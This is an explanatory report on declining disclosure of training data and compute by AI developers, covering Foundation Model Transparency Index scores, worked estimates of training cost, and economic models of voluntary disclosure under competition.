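# Why AI developers disclose less about training data and compute as competition intensifies

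## What can a developer disclose about training data and compute, and to whom?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has two main inputs. Training data is everything the model learns from. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers write as a power of ten, such as 10^26. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability, once published a good deal about both, but most no longer do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies' openness, lists data and compute among the subjects on which companies reveal least.

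Competition is the obvious explanation for why developers disclose less, and copyright lawsuits and fear of theft are plausible alternatives. Each may explain why developers withhold one kind of information but not another. A company might name its data sources but not their proportions, or give a regulator a compute figure that it withholds from competitors.

### From raw text to a finished model

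Developers first collect data by crawling the web, downloading public datasets, licensing material from publishers, reusing what customers type into their products, paying people to write new examples, and generating synthetic text with other models. Wan and colleagues ask separate questions about each method, such as which five sources supplied the most material, how a website can refuse the crawler, what the licensors earned, and what instructions the human writers followed.

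Before training, developers use software to filter duplicates, junk and other unwanted material out of the raw data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reviews research in which removing duplicates reduced how much a model memorised, while some filters disproportionately discarded text associated with minority groups. A developer can disclose which filtering methods it used, what each was for, and how it implemented them. Without the implementation details, readers may know that a developer removed low-quality pages but not what it counted as low quality.

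In pretraining, a model then learns to predict the filtered text one fragment at a time. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. At each step it predicts the next fragment across a batch of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts afterwards, so lower is better; perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve there in December 2026, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's. Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

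A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour through example answers to imitate, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Some developers add a midtraining phase before post-training, on more specialised text such as code and mathematics. Under the working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the datasets shrink from phase to phase, and the post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. A developer could therefore list its largest sources by volume accurately and disclose almost nothing about the data that taught the model how to behave. A loss curve has a similar gap, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

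The fullest reports cover training stage by stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 16 billion weights, accompanies a release of the data mixtures, the training code, and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from each of six stages.

### Names, proportions, methods and the data itself

A developer might report that it trained its model on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Islam and Zaman point out that readers who know only the name can't tell which pages the developer selected or how it transformed them.

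Proportions are more informative than a list of sources, because a developer can draw on a small, good source far more often than its size would suggest. Meta's report on its first Llama model named sources and gave each one's share of the training mix. Its later reports gave broader descriptions or shares by category, though the Llama 3.1 report covered data processing in some detail. The mix is probably worth more to a rival than the names, because anyone might guess that a model was trained on Common Crawl, but a mixture that works may have taken many experiments to find.

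Some questions can be answered only with the dataset itself, such as whether a model had already seen the questions in a benchmark (a standard test) before developers scored it. Islam and Zaman recount that researchers who searched C4, a public web corpus, found benchmark material and unexpected sources in it. A few developers do publish their datasets. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, anyone can download every training dataset behind the model, with its version and licence.

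A developer can publish its training data without describing what the data contains. Islam and Zaman scored 41 model releases on 24 pretraining criteria taken from the transparency index. Fourteen of the releases were fully open, with substantial access to training code and data. None of those fourteen met the criterion for a breakdown by language, and only three met the criterion for a breakdown by subject. An outsider with the files could produce these breakdowns, but it would take patient work.

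Releasing a model's weights lets anyone download and run the model, but it does not reveal the training data. Each training step combines the influence of many examples into one small adjustment to the weights, and later steps adjust them further. The finished weights contain no list of the texts used, and nobody knows how to reverse the process. Researchers have recovered individual training examples from models' outputs, some with personal information in them, but a recovered passage shows only that the passage was in the data. It does not show what else the data included, in what proportions, or what the filters removed.

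The audit supports this. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 of the 24 criteria, against 16.07 for the fully open ones. Part of that gap comes from how Islam and Zaman grouped the releases, which depended partly on whether data and code were available. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the dataset, one met the criterion for naming public datasets, and none gave a breakdown by subject or enough description for an outsider to replicate the data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release weights, but Wan and colleagues class all three as relatively opaque.

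### What a compute figure contains

A developer can report compute as the number of operations performed. It can also report the hardware (how many chips, of what type, from which provider), the length of the run, the energy used or the cost. Any of these may cover only the final training run, which produced the released model, or may also include earlier experiments. A company can also disclose how it divides its computing power among teams and purposes.

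A developer might announce a final run of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the value that Denain and Wu (2026) use in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this example assumes that they sustain 4 × 10^14, about 40% of the peak. It also assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

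- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations a second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

A reader can infer the rough scale of the training run from this one number. The run would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days, or 10,000 chips for more than nine months. Readers can use that to narrow down who could have trained the model, and they can compare it with other models whose developers report the same quantity.

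The dollar figure is much less certain than the operation count. Denain and Wu assume that H800s sustain only 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Prices also change. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate for the H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800, at $3.53 an hour in mid-October.

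| Share of peak sustained | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $140 million |
| 40% | $2.74 | 69 million | $190 million |
| 40% | $3.53 | 69 million | $245 million |
| 35% | $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | 187 million | $560 million |

So a developer can publish its operation count without revealing its costs or efficiency, which a competitor would like to know. The count also does not reveal the model's design, because a large model that reads less text and a smaller one that reads more can require the same total. It does not show how the work splits between pretraining and post-training. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10^26 operations. Readers learned that this included post-training only from a later clarification on Twitter, according to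 backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The largest omission is the experiments. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models. If OpenAI's ratio applied to the example, the $140 million run would be part of roughly $1.4 billion in spending on research compute. The estimates have wide error bars and measure money rather than computing operations. Those for the Chinese companies exist only because both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

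Leaving experiments out of compute figures can reverse a comparison between models. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more. A reader with only the final-run figures would conclude that OpenAI was scaling down its compute.

Developers often disclose only partial compute figures. Only two of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited met the criterion for final-run compute. Some of the others included chip-hours or a compute budget, but not the method or the stage of training that the number covered.

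How a company divides its compute is a newer kind of disclosure. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026 that the company sampled. That percentage depends heavily on how a company classifies its work. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so a company with looser rules could report a higher share for the same activity. Still, Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute itself is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

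### Who receives the information

A developer can disclose information publicly, which lets competitors read it as well as journalists and customers. It can also disclose information confidentially to a regulator, or to another named party, that must not pass it on. The regulator can compare an exact figure with a legal limit, but everyone else has to trust that it did so competently. A developer can also share information with approved researchers and auditors, who may see more than a regulator asks for and can publish their conclusions while the evidence stays private. Some of them work through structured access, which lets them run tests or queries on a model or dataset without taking a copy.

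It matters legally who receives this information because much of it may qualify as a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means, so a rival that works out a data mixture for itself has not stolen it. A developer gives up the secret if it publishes the mixture, but can still claim to have protected it after showing it to an auditor bound to confidentiality.

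In alignment oversight, people outside the developer check whether a model pursues the goals and stays within the limits that its developer intends. They test the finished model, and can also use facts about its training. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which changes to pretraining affected a model's behaviour even though post-training was identical, so an account of post-training alone would have left out the cause.

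A developer can disclose the same facts to different audiences in different levels of detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep an internal log of every job on its chips, recording who started it, how many chip-hours it took and what code and data it used. The public would get a short summary, perhaps every two weeks, verified by a third-party auditor. In the paper's invented example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 21% to serving customers (including 2% whose results feed back into training), 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. Rivals would learn roughly how the company divides its compute, but nothing about what any particular dataset contains.

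Some of this already happens on a small scale. The evaluation group METR has reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where non-public evidence informed its conclusions, and on those points the public has to trust METR. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors.

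## Has disclosure fallen, and how is it measured?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, contains results from dozens of exams but very little about how OpenAI made the model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that its data came from the public internet and from licensors, and that OpenAI adjusted the model using human feedback after pretraining. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how it built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also planned to give more technical details to some third parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

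Less than three years earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3 in far more detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the model had 175 billion weights and 96 layers, and was trained on Nvidia V100 chips with 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and predicts. The paper also gave the mix of datasets used for training.

| Dataset | Times the model read it | Share of training mix | Size (billions of tokens) |
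|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

A rival could see from this that OpenAI had used less than half of its filtered web text while repeating Wikipedia more than three times. Brown and colleagues also explained the filtering that cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes. They admitted that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

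Readers could also estimate GPT-3's training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so GPT-3 needed roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 operations. Readers couldn't do this for GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld the number of weights and the number of tokens. OpenAI did plot GPT-4's loss against training compute, but on a scale where GPT-4's own compute equals 1. The chart shows how well OpenAI had predicted the loss from much smaller runs, but not how much compute the final run used.

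The GPT-3 paper also described Books1 and Books2, which together made up 16% of the training mix, only as "two internet-based books corpora". Whatever the reason for that vagueness, it predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the race that followed.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Two reports from one company can't establish a trend across the industry. The best attempt to measure one is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in October 2023. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model.) They score one flagship model per company on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data, labour and compute. The rest cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and how people obtain and use it.

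Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. Each company then sees its scores and can contest them. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions in 2025, so careless scoring is probably not a large source of error. The meaning of a point is less clear. Every indicator counts the same, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all of them do, as for publishing its training compute. Since 2025, a company that doesn't have the information for an indicator can also get the point by naming the supplier that has it.

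The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Much of the 2024 rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for information that was already public, but in 2024 they asked companies to report on the same 100 indicators, and fourteen did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that information companies first published during this process added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44.

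Compute scores rose the most, from an average of 17% to 51% of the available points, and six companies gave new information about how much compute they had used. Scores on data rose from 20% to 34%, although the score for letting outsiders see the data fell from 20% to 7%. Some companies barely responded to the researchers' questions. OpenAI gained one point in all, for explaining what had happened to a tool for detecting AI-written text. The 2024 figure therefore partly measures how companies respond to direct questions from researchers.

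### The 2025 scores

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and the 2025 editions, six of them in the first edition as well.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
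| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |

Among the six companies scored in every edition of the index, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and now have the lowest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, reports that Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report and that Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late.

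The thirteen companies in the 2025 edition averaged 31% on how they acquire data, 15% on the size and make-up of the data, and 26% on compute. Two companies that sell to businesses, IBM and Writer, raised these averages considerably. Both got full marks on compute, and they were the only companies to disclose the compute used in their final training runs. The other eleven averaged 12% on compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned one point out of nine, for disclosing whose computing clusters they had used. Wan and colleagues found that disclosure was poorest for the models that probably took the most compute.

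AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the clearest example of a company withholding information it used to disclose. In 2024 it published its flagship model's training compute (6 × 10^23 operations), energy use, carbon emissions and dataset size (1.2 trillion tokens). In 2025 it withheld all four for a newer model. It had previously listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, but now reported only "about 1,500 processors" in a rough 60:40 split. For environmental impact, it referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It still scored 92% on how it acquires data. The compute it disclosed in 2024 was only about twice GPT-3's and less than a hundredth of a training run of 10^26 operations, so AI21 was not hiding the scale of a frontier model when it stopped disclosing compute.

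### How much of the fall is real?

Most of the 17-point drop in the average comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five developers that averaged about 63 in the 2024 edition were absent in 2025, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, about a third of the 17-point drop. Among those nine, IBM's and Writer's scores rose steeply, while the average for the other seven fell from 54 to 39.

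Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators. They kept only 9 of the 100 as they were, reworked or recombined others to make 36, and wrote 55 new ones. They deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a description as loose as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in post-training. A company could therefore have lost points while publishing the same facts in both years. IBM and Writer did better on the new test, but nobody can say how much of Meta's 29-point drop or OpenAI's 14-point drop comes from the changes to the indicators.

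The compute indicators were revised less than most, so the drop from 51% to 26% in that category is somewhat more trustworthy, although it is also affected by the change in which companies were scored. Individual companies' answers are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta went from reporting 16,000 chips of a named type to reporting only the type, which Wan and colleagues class as a partial regression.

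Meta's case shows that a worse score does not always mean less information. Meta published the chip type and the total chip time for pretraining the Llama 4 models, 7.38 million hours. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier worked example, pretraining took about 10^25 operations. The older disclosure gave the number of chips but not the length of the run, so readers could not have made this estimate from it.

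The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that didn't write their own, and those six scored about half as much as the others. Some of that gap must come from the method, because outside researchers can't find facts that a company has never published. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

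But Wan and colleagues also looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. Companies that wrote no report averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the rest, so they seem to be somewhat less open in general. Non-participation complicates the comparison between years for Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral had also replaced its open-weight flagship with a closed model. Meta and OpenAI wrote reports in both years, so non-participation cannot explain their lower scores.

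The industry-wide fall from 58 to 40 is therefore mostly an artefact. There is much stronger evidence that disclosure declined at Meta and OpenAI, and that particular companies withdrew particular facts. The trend also depends on the starting year. The six companies with a full record averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so their average is higher than when the index began, even though the test has become harder. Most of that gain comes from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started very low.

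### Evidence from a second index

The AI Index, a separate annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, reports that frontier labs have stopped disclosing parameter counts (the number of weights in a model). Developers also withhold the dataset size and training time for several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth because the largest models are missing from the chart.

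These omissions also affect outside estimates of compute. Epoch AI can count operations from a model's design and training data, much as in the rule of thumb for GPT-3, or estimate compute from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it. When it can do neither, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch AI is more likely to need this last method when developers withhold size, data and duration. It is presumably the least precise method, since a model can score well for reasons other than compute.

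Training code is also scarcer. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it and open-sourced it for four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Part of this shift may reflect who now builds notable models, since companies alone produced 87 of the 95. Epoch AI also selects the models by hand, so its database doesn't include every model. Still, whether a parameter count is missing doesn't depend on anyone's scoring rules, and the missing counts agree with the transparency index's findings on the largest companies. The AI Index's chapter on transparency, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), repeats the averages of 37, 58 and 40, so it adds no further support.

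Neither series yet covers disclosure in late 2026. Stanford CRFM still lists the December 2025 edition of the transparency index as current, and that edition scored models that were flagships in May 2025. The AI Index findings that Stanford HAI announced in November 2026 cover public sentiment, the labour market and investment. The scores therefore predate the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published at the end of 2026 and any effect of the data summaries that EU law now requires.

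### Priorities, pressure and cause

Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, and that systemic pressures matter less. In each large upstream category, at least one company scored 0% and another 90% or more, so they argue that industry conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure. They accept that shared pressures, such as copyright litigation and the competitive value of compute, can explain why upstream scores are low overall.

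Companies do not all face the same pressure, which makes the argument weaker than it looks. IBM put the total cost of its flagship model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million, both far below the cost of a frontier model. Both companies sell to business customers, who may reward openness. A company that would lose little by disclosing can more easily make disclosure a priority.

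Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies with the most at stake, all scored in the middle of the 2025 index, between 31 and 46. Together they earned four of the 45 points available for compute. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, though Meta's pattern differs from the other four. All five companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank and gain little from a high one. This explanation is based on incentives, so it is in tension with the claim that priorities matter most.

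Competition is one possible incentive to disclose less, but falling scores during a period of competition don't prove that competition caused the fall. Copyright litigation and security worries grew in the same years, and the index does not measure how much competition each company faced. Bommasani and colleagues warn that changes in corporate behaviour are notoriously hard to attribute, since several causes usually act together and companies seldom explain their behaviour. Scores also rose in 2024, when companies were already competing.

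The pattern of what companies withhold is more informative than the average. If they were mainly hiding things from rivals, they would withhold what rivals can use and publish the rest. The 2025 scores fit that fairly well, with companies averaging 69% on their acceptable-use policies and 26% on compute. The declines fit less well. Meta lost more points on indicators about the model itself than on its inputs. It also stopped listing the behaviours it prohibits in its models, and OpenAI gave less detail about how it enforces its usage rules, although rivals would gain very little from either kind of information.

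Some of this may be because companies rushing to release a model don't spare the staff to document it, which would fit Meta's missing technical report and Google's late one. One company that declined to take part in the 2025 index told the researchers that its team was too busy. Competition would then reduce disclosure without anyone deciding to keep a secret, and the score would be the same whether a company withheld information deliberately or lacked the time to publish it.

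Companies' own explanations are the most direct evidence of motive. For 27 indicators in 2025, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued that an operation count, together with the parameter count and a summary of the data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". This argument has some merit, because anyone who knows the compute and the parameter count can work backward from the rule of thumb to estimate how much text the model was trained on. Google also cited security, saying that bad actors could use the same numbers for reverse engineering.

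Google cited a different danger, data poisoning, as a reason to limit disclosure about training data. In data poisoning, attackers plant harmful text where a developer will collect it. Wan and colleagues instead point to the copyright lawsuits, an explanation that a company being sued has little reason to volunteer.

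## Why would competition make silence pay?

A company that withholds information from rivals also withholds it from customers and investors, who may suspect the worst. In 1981 two economists separately argued that this suspicion should lead almost every firm to disclose what it knows.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller can label the box or leave it blank, but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. So the seller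 does best to print the exact number.

The argument also applies to a market with many firms. Suppose their quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If every firm is silent, buyers pay 50, the average. Firms above 50 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do.
2. The firms that are still silent now average 25, and buyers pay them only that. Firms between 25 and 50 gain by speaking.
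3. The price of a silent firm falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only the very worst firm has no reason to speak.

Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't depend on competition. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers would disclose their quality in a market that anyone can enter, and set out to show that even a monopolist would. If the argument held everywhere, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

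Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for treating anything withheld as unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to withhold nothing.

Milgrom noted that this requires a buyer who can check each fact and also the salesman's statement that he has reported everything. Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In that case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly infers that the others are no better than the worst of those reported, but never learns what they were.

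### When buyers can't tell secrecy from ignorance

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the firm has the information. Two papers from the 1980s, by Dye and by Jung and Kwon, dropped this assumption. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general solution. In the example above, suppose one firm in five doesn't know its own quality and can't prove that it doesn't. Informed firms with a quality below about 31 then stay silent. Buyers can't distinguish them from the uninformed firms, whose average quality is 50, so they pay about 31 for any silent firm.

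This reasonably explains why companies don't disclose facts they may never have measured, such as how much of a dataset is in a particular language. But a company must know how many chips it rented, so silence about facts like that needs another explanation.

### Adding a cost of disclosure

Robert Verrecchia gave the best-known explanation for why firms withhold information in 1983. In his model, buyers are still suspicious of silence, but disclosure costs the firm something. One such cost is proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia's 2001 survey of the field, calls it "arguably the most compelling" of the costs that could explain silence.

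Take the same firms, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let disclosure cost each of them an amount *c*. A firm of quality *t* that proves its quality receives *t* from buyers and keeps *t* − *c*. If all the firms below *t* are silent, buyers pay a silent firm their average, *t*/2. The firm is indifferent between speaking and silence when

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

Firms below 2*c* stay silent and firms above it speak.

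| Cost of disclosure | Which firms are silent | Share silent | What buyers pay a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none but the very worst | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | those below 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 30 | those below 60 | 60% | 30 |
| 50 or more | all | 100% | 50 |

If competition raises the cost of disclosure from 10 to 30, the share of firms that stay silent triples. A firm of quality 50 would previously have received 40 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent. Now it would receive 20 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent.

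Only half of the increase in the threshold comes directly from the higher cost. If buyers had still paid 10 for a silent firm, the threshold would have risen from 20 to 40. But once firms of middling quality fall silent, silence is less of a bad sign and buyers pay more for silent firms, so the firms between 40 and 60 stop disclosing too. A modest rise in the cost of disclosure can therefore cause a large fall in disclosure, because each firm that falls silent makes silence more profitable for the next.

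Firms in this model would also like to commit to silence in advance. Buyers pay 50 on average whatever the firms disclose, because their estimates of silent firms' quality are right on average. When disclosure costs 10, four in five firms disclose, so the average cost is 8 per firm. A firm that doesn't yet know its own quality therefore expects to keep 42 if it decides case by case and 50 if it can commit never to disclose. Smith notes that the disclosure cost is a loss to the firms but not necessarily to society, because rivals may benefit from the proprietary information. A blanket confidentiality policy could therefore make sense for a company, even though it would sometimes have good news to report.

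The model makes the strong assumptions that quality is a single number the firm knows and can prove, that buyers know the firm knows it, and that managers care about what the market thinks of the firm today. It also assumes that quality is evenly spread, which is only for convenience, although the rule *t* = 2*c* depends on it.

The assumption that disclosure costs every firm the same amount matters more. A better production method is presumably worth more to a rival, so suppose disclosure costs a firm a fixed fraction of its quality. If the fraction is below one half, unravelling is complete and every firm discloses. Above one half, there are two stable outcomes. If buyers expect disclosure, they treat a silent firm as worthless, so firms disclose. If buyers expect silence, they pay 50 for a silent firm, and even the best firm would keep less than 50 by disclosing. Disclosure then depends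 on custom as well as cost, and an industry could move from openness to secrecy without further change in cost.

Verrecchia also points out that proprietary costs fade with time. A firm may then delay a disclosure instead of withholding it for good.

### Does competition raise the cost?

Verrecchia's 1983 model takes the cost of disclosure as given, so it doesn't explain why more competition would raise that cost. Economists who have tried to derive the cost from how firms compete have reached conflicting results.

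The clearest case of competition encouraging disclosure is the threat of a new rival. Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, modelled an established firm facing one potential entrant. Good news about the market pleases the firm's investors but attracts the entrant, while bad news does the opposite.

If entry is cheap, or outsiders are already optimistic about the market, a rival will probably enter even if the established firm stays silent. A firm with bad news then publishes it to keep the rival out, while a firm with good news has little left to protect and publishes to please investors, so the result is full disclosure. If entry is expensive or outsiders are pessimistic, silence may be enough to keep the rival out, and a firm with good news may prefer to say nothing. A serious threat of entry can therefore increase disclosure. Verrecchia has objected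 that entry models exaggerate how well bad news deters rivals.

Rivals that are already in the market can't be deterred in the same way. *Competitive Disadvantage and Discretionary Disclosure in Industries* (Clinch and Verrecchia, 1997) studied two existing producers with private information about demand for their products. The firms withheld news of very high or very low demand, and the probability of disclosure fell as competition between them intensified. The competition explanation depends on this result, but Smith notes that it holds only if a firm can produce a negative quantity, which one might interpret as buying goods on the market and storing them.

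Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, compared four cases of competition between two firms. The firms compete by choosing either how much to produce or what price to charge, and their private information is about either demand, which affects both of them, or their own costs. Each firm chooses a disclosure policy before learning this information.

| | Information about demand | Information about own costs |
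|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | Stay silent | Disclose |
| Firms choose prices | Disclose | Stay silent |

Whether sharing news helps or hurts a firm depends on how its rival reacts. When firms choose quantities, news of strong demand leads the rival to produce more, which pushes the price down and hurts the firm that shared the news. News that the firm has low costs leads the rival to expect it to produce more and to cut back in response, which helps the firm. When firms choose prices, news of strong demand encourages the rival to charge more, which lets both firms charge more. News of low costs leads the rival to expect a price cut and lower its own price, which hurts the firm.

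Firms choose these policies in advance. Darrough finds that silence is harder to sustain once a firm has the information, because its rival will guess why it is silent. Firms that compete by choosing quantities disclose almost everything about demand, while firms that choose prices can often still hide their costs, particularly if their products are close substitutes.

Matching a real industry to a cell of the table is hard, and Verrecchia lists the sensitivity of such results to modelling assumptions as one of the two main problems with this literature. Smith suggests the simpler test of asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its rivals. If it is, the firm bears a proprietary cost when it shares the news. If the news would discourage rivals, the firm gains from publishing it, both from investors and from the rivals' retreat.

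All of these models concern information that changes what a rival chooses to do, whereas a technical method changes what a rival is able to do. Smith suggests that a constant cost, as in the 1983 model, may be adequate for details that help a competitor's technological development. That simple threshold model is therefore probably the better guide to why a company hides a method such as its data mixture, while the models of prices and quantities are more relevant to its expansion plans.

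Cheynel and Ziv (2020), in *On Market Concentration and Disclosure*, come closest to linking the two kinds of model. They derive the cost of disclosure from competition between firms that choose how much to produce, and find that this cost rises with the number of competitors and with how easily customers can switch between their products. But Bertomeu and Liang (2014), in *Voluntary Disclosure Along Business Cycles*, predict that silence will be common in highly concentrated industries, where there are few competitors. In their model, firms may learn about future demand before their competitors do.

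### What companies actually do

*Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2014) compares American industries using Census Bureau measures of how much of each industry a few firms control. In the more concentrated industries, managers forecast earnings less often and less far ahead, and analysts rated the companies' disclosure lower. When raising money, these companies preferred private placements, which carry minimal disclosure requirements, to public share offerings. Ali and colleagues think proprietary costs are the likely reason.

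Greater secrecy in concentrated industries can be consistent with the idea that competition causes secrecy. These industries have fewer competitors, but each firm's plans matter much more to its rivals in an industry of four large firms than in one of four hundred. Concentration could therefore mean fierce rivalry among a few firms that watch each other closely, or a comfortable market in which nobody presses them to explain themselves. Comparing concentrated industries with others can't separate these possibilities.

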